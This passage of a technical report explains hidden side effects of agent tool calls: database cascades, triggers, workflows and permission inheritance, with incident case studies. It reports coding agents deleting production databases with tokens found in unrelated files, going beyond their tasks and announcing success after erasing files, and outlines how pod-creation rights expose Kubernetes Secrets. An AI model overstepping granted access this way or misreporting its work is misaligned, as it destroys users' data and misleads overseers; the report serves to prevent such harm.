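# Hidden side effects of agent actions: how operations change more than they say, and how to document it

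## What an operation changes, and what counts as a hidden side effect

A hidden side effect of a software operation is a change it causes that is not evident from its name, description or inputs. For example, deleting a database may also delete its backups, and moving a meeting may release the room. Programmers and administrators have dealt with such effects for decades, but the effects matter more now that AI agents do part of this work. An agent here is an AI model that acts on software by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. An operation is anything a program will do on request that may change something, such as an API request (a message from one program to another), a typed command or a button press. A tool is an operation offered to an agent with a name, a description and a list of inputs.

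### One update, 88 changes

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on a sandbox copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run IT support, and filled it with mock data. Their appendix contains the audit log of a single update to an incident, the record of a reported IT fault. An audit log is a system's record of which fields changed, with their old and new values. The log for this update has 88 entries across four tables: 78 created, 10 modified and none deleted. One table holds the incidents. Judging by their names, the other three, `task_sla`, `metric_instance` and `sla_breakdown_by_assignment`, hold agreed deadlines, measurements, and the time each assignee has used up.

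The tool's specification is much shorter, consisting of the phrase "Parameters for updating an incident" and fourteen inputs, each with a short description such as "Priority of the incident". One input identifies the record, so a caller can set at most thirteen fields. Even if a call set all thirteen, 75 of the 88 changes would not correspond to anything in the specification.

The figure of 88 could overstate or understate how much changed. Each entry is one field, so the 78 "created" entries are field values and probably belong to far fewer new records. But Gupta and colleagues removed the platform's system tables from their logs, and some actions cause hundreds of further changes in those tables. None of this is a malfunction. A company that promises response times wants its deadline records to change when a ticket does, but a caller who has only the specification cannot learn that this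 happens.

### Declared and actual effects

State is everything stored or in force in the affected systems: records, permissions, schedules, approvals, files and messages sent. For a database, Gupta and colleagues define it as the union of all records in all tables, which in a large company is far too much for anyone to inspect. A person can instead inspect a state diff, which lists the differences between the states before and after a call. In their version, each item gives the table, column, old value and new value.

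Write *A* for the actual effects of a call, meaning all changes that it causes, and *D* for the declared effects, meaning the changes that the tool's name, description, inputs and labels disclose. The hidden side effects are the set difference:

*H* = *A* \ *D*

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, use the same idea for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for discovering and calling tools. In their terms a tool has undeclared side effects whenever its actual effects are not a subset of the claimed ones. Their opening example is a weather tool. Counting the answer itself as an effect, the sets are:

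- *A* = {return the weather, save the city to a usage history, update the user's profile, send an analytics event}
- *D* = {return the weather}
- *H* = {save the city to a usage history, update the user's profile, send an analytics event}

The developer may have added all three hidden items for a harmless reason, such as improving later recommendations. They are still hidden, because the model chooses the tool from its name, inputs and description, without access to the code. Such a mismatch can arise without an attacker. Shi and colleagues list imprecise specifications, outdated documentation and features that change after someone writes the description.

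The opposite difference, *D* \ *A*, is a separate fault. If a tool's description says it searches local and cloud files but it searches only the local ones, the tool does less than it declares, but it makes no undeclared change. Vague descriptions are harder to classify. "Process local files" could mean searching, renaming or deleting them, and Shi and colleagues put such cases in a separate category. When looking for hidden side effects, it is safer to count an effect as declared only if a reader could have named it from the description.

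The set *A* also depends on the state in which the call happens. The same update may start a deadline for one customer's ticket but not for another's. A complete description therefore has to cover every effect the call can have and the conditions under which each occurs.

### Direct, indirect, delayed and external effects

An operation's direct effects are the changes its own code makes. Its indirect effects are the changes that follow when something else in the system reacts. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of a switch. Toggling it directly changes only its position, but if the switch is part of a circuit, a light may also go out. In business software, much of this connection between parts consists of business rules, logic that an organisation sets up to run automatically when a record changes. The ServiceNow environment contains more than 4,000 of them,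 and they most likely produced the new deadline and measurement values in the incident case.

Which effects count as direct depends on the observer. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that booking a flight is a single step for the caller but, for the provider, a workflow of further operations whose depth the caller does not know. The distinction still matters when looking for effects, because direct effects are in the operation's code, while indirect ones are in rules and settings that the code may never mention.

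Thielscher extends the switch example. Somebody in the darkened room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the implosion sets off the fire alarm. As an informal guide to how much of this belongs to the toggling itself, Thielscher suggests that one step of change covers everything that happens until somebody has the chance to intervene, for instance by stopping the chair. Anything later is a delayed effect. The guide suits software well because it does not depend on elapsed time. Nobody can intervene before a rule that runs inside the same database transaction, so its changes belong to the same step. When a nightly job deletes files without an owner, that is a delayed effect, because a person has several hours to stop the job. A state diff taken a minute after the call will not contain the deletion.

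External effects occur outside the systems that the caller can reach. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. The withdrawal doesn't reverse the supplier's action. Since no later call can reverse it either, they conclude that the only enforceable protection is to control whether and when outsiders see the effect. The four tool classes in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reflect a similar view. Each tool in a training environment has a declared class: pure (it only computes), read, write or destructive. Sending an email is classed as destructive, as is deleting a calendar event. Sending only adds a message to the mailbox, but it can't be undone once the recipients have read it.

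An effect can have several of these properties at once. A reminder that a business rule sends to customers the next morning is indirect, delayed and external. None of these properties determines whether an effect is hidden. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a file search first opens the folder's permissions to every user. That effect is direct but hidden, because the description omits it. If a calendar tool's description mentions the emails to attendees, the emails are an indirect effect but not a hidden one.

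### Mistakes by the agent

Many accidents with agents happen because the agent chooses the wrong action, not because the action has a hidden side effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 130 of them, the model chose an action that did not match the user's intent. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27, with some overlap. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command shell reads an unescaped tilde as that directory's name. The delete command worked as its manual describes, but the agent had given it the wrong target.

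A change can be treated as hidden if a careful reader of the tool's name, description and inputs, who also knew what the call pointed at, would not have predicted it. Such a reader would have predicted the change in the tilde case but not in the incident update, since nothing in the fourteen inputs suggests new values in `metric_instance`. Zhong and colleagues also found cases closer to the incident update. A request to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code inside the script. In 31 reports, an uninformative prompt of this sort contributed to the harm. The reports come from what people chose to post on GitHub, forums and social media, and from a vulnerability database, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often either kind of accident happens.

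Picking the wrong target and missing a hidden side effect call for different remedies. A more careful model will pick the wrong target less often. But careful reading won't reveal a side effect that is missing from everything the model has read. The model would have to already know the system or inspect it.

### What a success message shows

An agent's call typically returns a success message, an error code or the requested record. This response usually omits the call's indirect changes, as Gupta and colleagues note, so two very different states can produce the same response.

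Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, works this out for lost replies. In one case a request takes effect on the server but the confirmation never arrives; in the other the request has no effect. The agent sees a timeout both times:

*O*(*s*<sub>commit</sub>) = *O*(*s*<sub>no-commit</sub>)

Repeating the call may duplicate an irreversible effect if the first call took effect, but not repeating it leaves the task undone if the first call didn't. Wang argues that a stronger model may guess better which state is more likely, but that no model can guarantee the right next step when both states produce the same observation.

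The argument carries over to calls that succeed. Suppose that an update sometimes cancels an approval, and that the tool returns "Incident updated" whether or not this has happened. The message is then equally probable in both cases, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(cancelled | message) / P(intact | message) = P(cancelled) / P(intact)

The message is good evidence that the requested change took place, but it provides no evidence about the approval. Wang compared agents from three model families with and without checking the postcondition, which is what must hold after an operation succeeds. Incorrect final reports fell by 27.8 percentage points with the check, though the benefit varied strongly between models. An additional check helps only if it covers the side effect, and a check of the requested outcome would still pass with the approval gone.

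Agents report success on this thin basis. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which they could establish the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### The frame problem and the ramification problem

Researchers ran into these difficulties when they tried to describe actions in formal logic, long before there were agents with tools. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) raised what became known as the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. In their example, to prove that looking up a telephone number and then dialling it leads to a conversation, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has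 it after looking up the number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example, with one rule for painting an object and another for moving it. Those two rules do not logically imply that an object painted blue is still blue after somebody moves it into the garden. That conclusion needs an extra rule that moving preserves colour, and *M* actions and *N* properties would need nearly *M* × *N* such rules. A hundred tools and a thousand fields would need close to 100,000. Logicians now have workable solutions based on the common sense law of inertia, a default assumption that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary.

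Tool descriptions depend on the same unstated assumption. No one adds "does not alter the payroll" to the description of a tool that updates incidents. (In software specifications, such a statement is called a frame condition.) Readers assume that whatever the description omits is unchanged, so an omission misleads them more than it would in most other texts. The assumption is safe only when the description lists every effect.

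The ramification problem concerns effects that occur but that an action's description doesn't list. Thielscher starts from a circuit with two switches and a light that is on if and only if both switches are closed. Writing every indirect effect into the description of each action makes the number of descriptions grow exponentially. If one switch belongs to *n* circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, describing what happens when it is toggled takes 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> separate laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Adding a new dependency may also mean rewriting all of them.

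Thielscher's solution keeps the action's description short and records the dependencies separately as causal relationships. For example, closing switch 1 causes the light to go on if switch 2 is closed. The relationship needs a direction. If the rule said only that the light is on exactly when both switches are closed, one could equally conclude that, after switch 1 closes, switch 2 jumps open and the light stays off. Business software has the same structure, so when an administrator adds one business rule to the incident table, every tool that updates incidents may gain a new effect, even though nobody has changed the tools or their descriptions.

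In AI safety research, "side effects" has an older and different meaning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They described a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The robot may predict that the vase will fall, but its objective covers only the box and gives it no reason to avoid the vase. The remedies they considered therefore change the objective. One penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial one. They called this very naive, because the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. A more refined version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive. They suspected a connection with the frame problem. Hidden side effects of operations, however, result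 from faulty documentation. An agent with a faultless objective will still break the vase if the button is labeled only "move box" and nobody has mentioned that the vase is standing on the box.

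## Cascades: one change that sets off others

A cascade is a chain in which one change automatically causes others. Cascades can start from links between database rows, procedures stored in a database, rules that an organisation configures, or automations in other systems. People set these up deliberately, often years earlier and for a good reason. But whoever calls an operation usually sees only the first change in the chain, so the later ones can be hidden side effects.

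### Foreign keys

A relational database keeps records as rows in tables, and rows often refer to rows in other tables. An order, for instance, contains the number of the customer who placed it. If the designer declares that column a foreign key, the database rejects any order whose customer doesn't exist. The designer also has to decide what happens to the orders when somebody deletes the customer. In SQL, the standard database language, a short clause at the end of the line settles this:

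```sql
CREATE TABLE customers   (id INT PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);
CREATE TABLE addresses   (id INT PRIMARY KEY, customer_id INT REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE);
CREATE TABLE orders      (id INT PRIMARY KEY, customer_id INT REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE);
CREATE TABLE order_lines (id INT PRIMARY KEY, order_id INT REFERENCES orders ON DELETE CASCADE);
CREATE TABLE invoices    (id INT PRIMARY KEY, customer_id INT REFERENCES customers ON DELETE SET NULL);
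```

`CASCADE` deletes the dependent rows, while `SET NULL` keeps them but sets their reference to null. With neither clause, the database rejects the deletion if dependent rows exist.

Suppose that customer 17 has 2 addresses, 40 invoices and 40 orders with 5 lines each. The statement `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 17` then has these effects:

| Table | Rows removed | Rows changed |
|---|---|---|
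| `customers` | 1 | 0 |
| `addresses` | 2 | 0 |
| `orders` | 40 | 0 |
| `order_lines` | 200 | 0 |
| `invoices` | 0 | 40 (customer number emptied) |

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, returns `DELETE 1`, because its count leaves out the rows that a cascade removes. For a customer with *a* addresses and *n* orders of *m* lines each, the true number is:

*R* = 1 + *a* + *n* + *nm* = 1 + 2 + 40 + 200 = 243

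Most of the removed rows are in `order_lines`, which has no foreign key to `customers`, so anyone who searches the schema for such keys will find three other tables and miss this one. A trial on test data won't reveal the scale either, because the same statement removes only 4 rows for a test customer with one address and one order of one line.

The schema lists every foreign key, so an agent can compute this kind of cascade before running the statement, but only if the database itself does the cascading. Django, a popular web framework, by default uses its own code to delete dependent rows, and the database schema then does not include the rule.

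### Triggers, business rules and workflows

A foreign key can only delete dependent rows, change their reference or block the operation, but a trigger can change almost anything in the database. A trigger is a procedure that the database runs whenever somebody inserts, changes or deletes rows in a particular table.

Suppose the shop has a trigger on `order_lines` that puts the goods back into stock when someone deletes a line. That makes sense for an order cancelled before shipping. But PostgreSQL also fires the trigger for rows that a cascade deletes, so deleting customer 17 runs it 200 times. The stock table now includes goods that left the warehouse years ago. Neither the person who wrote the trigger for cancellations nor the person who wrote the foreign key to prevent orphaned orders planned this combination.

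Ordinary triggers run in the same transaction as the statement that fired them, so the database either completes all of the work or undoes all of it. If the stock trigger fails, the customer is not deleted. This protects only against errors, and the stock trigger in the example runs without one.

Business platforms add their own reactions to a change. Gupta and colleagues distinguish business rules from workflows in ServiceNow, the platform behind the incident update with 88 changes. A business rule acts immediately on the database, for example by setting one column based on others in the same table. A workflow can run through many steps and involve several systems, and their environment has 55 active workflows. Some run asynchronously, so they may still be making changes after the agent has received its response. The tool's developer can't include those later changes in the response because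 they haven't happened yet.

Chains also cross from one system into another, usually through an event, a message such as "customer created" that one program publishes and others act on. Atlassian (2022), which makes the project tracker Jira, describes this process in its own cloud. When a new customer signs up, the billing systems change first. Events then lead other services to create the customer's site, activate the products, and set up user identities, databases and third-party apps. A destruction event removes the customer's whole environment.

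Separate systems like these rarely share a transaction, so if the fourth one fails, the first three keep their changes. No single audit log contains the whole chain.

### Two workflows and one assignment

Each link in a cascade can be reasonable while the result is one that nobody would have chosen. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with company equipment. Every asset requires a certain clearance level, and nobody may receive an asset that requires more clearance than they have. Two workflows operate in the background:

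- When an asset assignment changes, the first workflow checks whether the user now has more than three assets. If so, it lowers the user's clearance by one.
- When a user's clearance changes, the second workflow removes every asset that requires more than the new level.

An agent has to assign assets D and E to User X. Both require exactly the clearance that X has, so both assignments look permitted. To trace what happens, suppose that X starts with clearance 3 and already holds A, B and C, which require only level 1:

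| Call | Response | Assets at first | Clearance | Assets after both workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign D | success | A, B, C, D | 3 → 2 | A, B, C |
| Assign E | success | A, B, C, E | 2 → 1 | A, B, C |
| Assign E again | success | A, B, C, E | 1 → 0 | none |

After two successful calls, X has neither of the new assets and has lost two levels of clearance. The second call also violated the constraint, because X's clearance was 2 by then and E requires 3. The third row shows what happens if the agent notices that E is missing and tries again. Retrying is sensible after a network fault, but here it removes the three assets X started with.

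Documenting only the first reaction would not have helped much, because the second workflow removes the assets. That workflow has no direct connection to assignments and runs whenever clearance changes, so other operations can trigger it too. One of the benchmark's constraints forbids moving a user to another group if the user would lose clearance and have to give up assets. A tool that appears only to edit group membership can therefore also remove a user's assets, such as a laptop.

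If the system had enforced the clearance constraint, the second call would have returned an error and the agent would have had a reason to stop. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that organisations could add such checks, but point out that they can be expensive to set up, may be temporary and do not suit every use. Experts designed these cases to produce cascades, so the example shows how a cascade can happen but not how often cascades cause trouble in real companies. The remaining cases in this section are real incidents, and all of them involve deletion.

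### PocketOS: the backups went with the volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Crane, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when a login credential did not match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk where the hosting company, Railway, stores a database. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, but the volume belonged to production. Crane says this took nine seconds.

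Much of this was the agent's error, since nobody had asked it to delete anything and it picked the wrong target. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the action, because the model wrote it afterward. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request, the locally stored token and the production volume.

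The loss of the backups was a hidden side effect in the strict sense. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes the operation in one sentence: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The caveat that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" is in a list at the bottom of a different Railway page, *Backups*. People make backups for exactly the situation in which the data is gone, so although "all its data" arguably includes the backups, few readers would take it that way, and Crane certainly did not.

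The operation's effects also depended on whether the caller used the dashboard or the API. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that a dashboard deletion waits 48 hours and comes with an emailed restoration link, whereas the API deletes at once. Agents mostly work through APIs, so their deletions usually had neither the delay nor the link.

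At first, the newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars, but their reservations no longer existed, and PocketOS rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them because the deletion had not affected Stripe.

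Crane wrote that account before Railway recovered the data. ABC News later reported that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two had spoken (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the cascading delete had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane had described those backups as deleted. It isn't clear from the two accounts whether Railway's systems erased them or only hid them, but either way PocketOS could not have restored them without Railway's help.

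Railway then changed the API so that deletions wait for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Deleting a volume still leads to the deletion of its backups. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume and recommends exporting copies elsewhere. Restoring a backup may also remove newer ones. The guide says it does, but the *Backups* page says the newer ones stay on the old volume.

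The delay has also made the response misleading in a new way. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's support forum, meirelon describes deleting a database service, which detaches its volume without removing it. When meirelon then deleted the volume, the response was `{"volumeDelete": true}`, but the volume was still there. After five attempts by different routes, meirelon reported a bug and learned that the first deletion had worked. The volume was in its 48-hour waiting period, which the response had not mentioned.

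### Automated backups at Amazon

Amazon's RDS, a service that runs databases for customers, has a similar link between a database and its backups, but Amazon documents it. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference page for the deletion request, states near the top that deleting a database also deletes all its automated backups, which can't be recovered, but keeps snapshots that the customer made by hand. In November 2018, Amazon gave customers the option to keep the automated backups until their normal retention period ends, as it announced in *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018). According to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, this option isn't available for Multi-AZ clusters, which are databases that run in several data centres at once.

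Only callers who make the request directly see this declaration. Many companies use Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, networks and databases to match a written configuration. Terraform's setting for deleting automated backups is on by default, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. Someone who tells Terraform to remove an entire environment may never have seen that setting or the Amazon page that explains it.

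In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes using the coding agent Claude Code and Terraform to deploy changes to a website in February 2026. The agent wiped the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a course platform with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and the automated snapshots disappeared too. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. As at PocketOS, the choice of target was a mistake, and the loss of the backups was a further effect.

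Amazon's support staff restored the database in about 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds 10% to the bill. The reference page describes the automated backups as unrecoverable, but elsewhere in its documentation AWS advises customers who accidentally delete a database to contact support immediately, since recovery might be possible for up to six days.

Sometimes the caller has no operation that reverses an effect, but the provider can still reverse it for a limited time. An agent should treat such an effect as irreversible, because help from the provider takes time, may cost money and isn't guaranteed.

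### HTTPie: a setting that erased 54,000 stars

HTTPie is an open-source tool for sending web requests. By early 2022, its code repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, had about 54,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, and more than 1,000 watchers, who receive notifications about the project. In HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars*, its founder recounts accidentally making the repository private. GitHub permanently removes all stars and watchers when a repository is made private, and it declined to help HTTPie.

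The founder had meant to hide the organisation's empty profile repository. On a personal account, the profile repository has the same name as the account, but an organisation's is called `.github`. The founder had just hidden the personal one and, from habit, chose the repository named after the organisation, which was its main project.

The effect was not hidden by the definition used here, because the confirmation box contained the sentence "You will permanently lose all stars and watchers of this repository", and the founder already knew about the rule. But the box looked the same for an empty repository as for one with ten years of followers, so it did not help the founder notice that this was the wrong repository. The founder proposes that such a box should state how many followers would be lost and show no warning when nothing else would change, because people stop reading warnings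 that appear every time. Callers who use an API do not see a confirmation box.

The founder noticed the mistake quickly and tried to make the repository public again. GitHub blocked this for half an hour, until its systems had finished removing the stars, and offered no way to stop the removal. Making the repository public afterwards did not bring back any of the followers.

GitHub did have the data. It had accidentally made one of its own repositories, GitHub Desktop, private and restored everything within hours. It refused to do the same for HTTPie, citing undesirable side effects and the cost, even after HTTPie offered to pay. It later restored a deleted repository for another project, T3, with all its stars. HTTPie had regained about 23,000 stars by August 2022, largely because the post attracted many readers. GitHub improved the confirmation box soon after the post appeared, without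 replying to HTTPie.

### Atlassian: whole sites instead of apps

On 5 April 2022, engineers at Atlassian ran a script to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. A site, in Atlassian's terms, is the container for all the products a customer has licensed. Within 23 minutes, the script had deleted 883 entire sites belonging to 775 customers. The outage lasted up to 14 days for some customers, and Atlassian published a detailed review of it.

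The team that requested the removal had supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of those of the apps on them, and the caller misunderstood which type they were. The deletion API accepted both types, and the type alone determined whether it deleted an app or an entire site. It gave no warning about which it was deleting.

Several ordinary precautions failed to catch this:

- Reviewers checked which API the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to.
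- The test in the staging environment could not reveal the problem, because the identifiers did not exist there.
- A first production run on 30 sites worked correctly, because its list of identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding.
- Automatic monitoring raised no alarm, because the sites had gone through the standard deletion process.

The first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the script started. Atlassian confirmed the connection to the script 67 minutes later.

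In iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, explains that the script also ran in the wrong mode, deleting items permanently instead of marking them for deletion, which is recoverable. A single call depended on two inputs, the target and the permanence of the deletion, and both were wrong.

Deleting the wrong sites was mainly a mistake about the target, but it also disabled part of what Atlassian needed to deal with the deletion. This effect was less obvious, even to people who knew the system. Along with each site, the script removed the site's web address and its administrators' contact details. Atlassian's support form requires a valid site address, so most of the affected customers could not use it to report that their site was gone. For days Atlassian had no reliable list of whom to contact, and its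 support queues, which sort tickets by the same identifiers, did not work properly.

Atlassian had backups, but each database also held the data of other customers who were still working, so it could not simply load an old copy. Its engineers had to extract and restore each affected customer's data separately. The first method created a new site with new identifiers. Since many other systems had stored the old ones, this took about 70 steps, including work with the makers of third-party apps, and around 48 hours for each batch of sites. The second method recreated the deleted records under their old identifiers, which eliminated more than half of the steps and reduced the time to about 12 hours per site. The engineers restored 112 sites with the first method and 771 with the second. Customers lost at most five minutes of data. For 57 of them, Atlassian initially restored some databases to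 an older state and recovered the missing data later.

The two methods show why it is hard to reverse a cascade by undoing only the visible change. Creating a new site with the same contents left every reference in other systems pointing to the deleted site, even though it seemed to undo the deletion.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites and committed to soft deletion, in which a system first marks data as deleted and erases it only after a waiting period. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete anything and had changed its emergency contact form so that customers could use it without logging in. It was also preparing a 14-day delay before deleted sites are erased. During those 14 days an administrator can ask for the site back, which protects the customer's data from a mistaken deletion. The delay doesn't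 prevent an outage, because users lose access to the site and its products immediately.

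## Permissions that spread beyond the grant

A change of permissions can let hundreds of people open thousands of files while adding only one record, whereas a cascade changes many. This is possible because systems work out who may do what from a few stored grants and some general rules. A grant is a record that gives an account or group certain rights over something, such as the right to read a folder. Its reach depends on what is in the folder, who belongs to the group and what else the rights make possible, and these details usually don't appear in the call that creates the grant.

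### Folders and projects

In Google Drive, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything inside it, at any depth, according to Google's current developer guide, *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*. A file's own settings can extend that access but can't reduce it.

The one exception is a folder with limited access, which only its owner and people with a direct grant can open. Everyone else with access to the parent folder can still see that it exists, so a name like "Redundancies" reveals something even to people who can't open the folder. The `inheritedPermissionsDisabled` field controls this, and setting it to `false` opens the folder to everyone who has access to the parent. The double negative is easy to misread, and Google's guide at one point mistakenly describes `false` as the value that removes access.

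These rules are recent. Until September 2025, users could restrict a single file inside a shared folder (Google Workspace, *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025). For programs that use the API, Google planned to start enforcing the new rules in February 2026 (Google Workspace, 2025). Google Workspace's *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026) then announced that the remaining restricted items would be converted to limited access, without changing who could open them. Under the new rules, a request to delete an inherited permission returns an error, though an older copy of Google's permissions guide still says such requests are possible in a personal Drive. An agent that relies on the older guide might share a folder and then find that it can't exclude the one confidential file. It has to move that file out of the folder, or into a limited-access folder, before sharing.

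Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources in a tree. An organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as virtual machines. Each level can have an allow policy, which lists who may do what. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, a resource's effective allow policy is the union of its own policy and those it inherits from the levels above. In Google's example, Kalani is an editor of a project, and Nur may publish to one message channel in it. The channel's own policy lists only Nur, but Kalani can edit the channel too because it inherits the project's policy.

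A union includes everything in each of its parts, so no allow policy on the channel can remove Kalani's access. To remove it, an administrator would have to change the project's policy or add a deny policy. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* explains that a deny policy blocks a permission even where an allow policy grants it.

### Groups inside groups

Administrators often give groups access, because editing one list of members is easier than editing many permissions. Many systems also let one group belong to another. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, everyone in the inner group then has the outer group's roles, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*.

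Other Microsoft services follow different rules. According to Microsoft's list of limits for Entra, its directory of users and groups, Conditional Access policies, which control when people may sign in, apply to members of nested groups, but app and licence assignments to the parent group do not. Microsoft's page on managing groups states without qualification that nested groups gain no access to resources assigned to the parent group. That conflicts with the Azure page, and an agent that had read only the page on managing groups would badly underestimate how many people an Azure role reaches.

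Nesting also lets anyone who can add people to the inner group give them the outer group's permissions. Some companies let any employee join certain workgroups. If an administrator nests one of these workgroups in a group that can read payroll data, any employee can get that data by joining the workgroup. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Google groups* advises against nesting access groups, partly because it becomes hard to tell who has access to what. The guide also notes that a policy restricting sharing to the company's own domain checks the group but not its members, so outsiders in the group can still get access.

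*Entra ID Enables Blocking for Nested Security Groups* (Office 365 for IT Pros, August 2026) describes a new Entra setting, `disableNesting`. A group with this setting can't contain another group or belong to one, so its member list shows everyone who has access through it. At the time, the setting was still under development and off by default. In the article's tests, it could be applied only when creating a group, so existing groups were unaffected.

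### Permissions that amount to stronger ones

Some permissions let their holder obtain others. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, groups related programs into namespaces and keeps their passwords and keys in records called Secrets. Suppose that an agent may start programs in a namespace but may not read its Secrets. It can still obtain them:

1. The agent requests a new Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs, and names a Secret in the Pod's configuration.
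2. Kubernetes starts the Pod and places the Secret inside it as a file.
3. The agent's program reads the file and sends the contents wherever the agent has told it to.

Nothing malfunctions here, since programs normally receive their passwords this way. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create workloads, meaning Pods and the resources that manage them, implicitly grants access to the namespace's Secrets. It also confers the rights of every service account there, because a Pod can run as any of them. (A service account is one that programs use instead of people.) The same page covers several other permissions that are stronger than they look:

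| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| `list` on Secrets | Reading their contents, which the list includes |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Running commands in every Pod on the machines concerned |
| `patch` on a namespace | Changing labels that can loosen its security and network rules |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issuing access tokens for existing service accounts |

The second row matters most for anyone who classifies tools by their verbs. A quick review would pass this permission as read-only because `get` normally means reading. Commands sent this way also bypass the audit log, so a later search won't find them there.

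Google Cloud's *Access control for organization resources with IAM* notes that anyone with the `setIamPolicy` permission can grant all other permissions. The Groups Admin role is a less obvious case. A company might give it to a deployment script that only needs to create groups, but the role also covers every existing group, so the script could add itself to any of them and gain that group's access. Google recommends a custom role that can create groups and manage only the groups it creates.

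In all these cases the holder still has to act to gain the stronger access. But nobody else has to approve that step, so it is prudent to count the stronger permission as granted from the start.

### Effective access and a worked count

Effective access is everything that accounts can do once all the rules of inheritance, membership and implied permissions have been applied until they add nothing new. In symbols, let *E*<sub>0</sub> be the stored grants and *F*(*E*) everything that follows from *E* in one step:

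*E*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *E*<sub>*k*</sub> ∪ *F*(*E*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The calculation stops when *E*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *E*<sub>*k*</sub>.

The rules have to be applied repeatedly because a permission added by one can lead to another. Suppose the group Developers can create workloads in a namespace, and one of its members is the group Website Relaunch, which includes a contractor. The first round extends the permission to Website Relaunch, and the second extends it to the contractor. The third adds permission for the contractor to read the namespace's Secrets. If one of those is a database password, a fourth round adds access to the database. Deny policies and limited-access folders have to be taken into account in every round rather than only at the end, because a permission the contractor doesn't have can't lead to others.

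For a count, take an invented case in which an agent shares a folder of 3,000 files with a group. The group's members are 12 people and one nested group of 200. If nobody had access before and nobody belongs to both groups, the single call creates this many person-file pairs:

(12 + 200) × 3,000 = 212 × 3,000 = 636,000

The request contains the folder's identifier, the group's address and a role. The response describes one new permission, and a state diff that covers only stored grants will also show one new entry. The true figure depends on details that appear in neither:

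| Situation | People × files | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 212 × 3,000 | 636,000 |
| 5 of the 12 also belong to the nested group | 207 × 3,000 | 621,000 |
| 600 of the files are in a limited-access subfolder | 212 × 2,400 | 508,800 |
| The platform ignores nested groups | 12 × 3,000 | 36,000 |

The number also grows after the call, because each new member of the nested group adds 3,000 pairs and each new file adds 212. The people who add them may not know about the original grant.

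### Operations that change access without mentioning it

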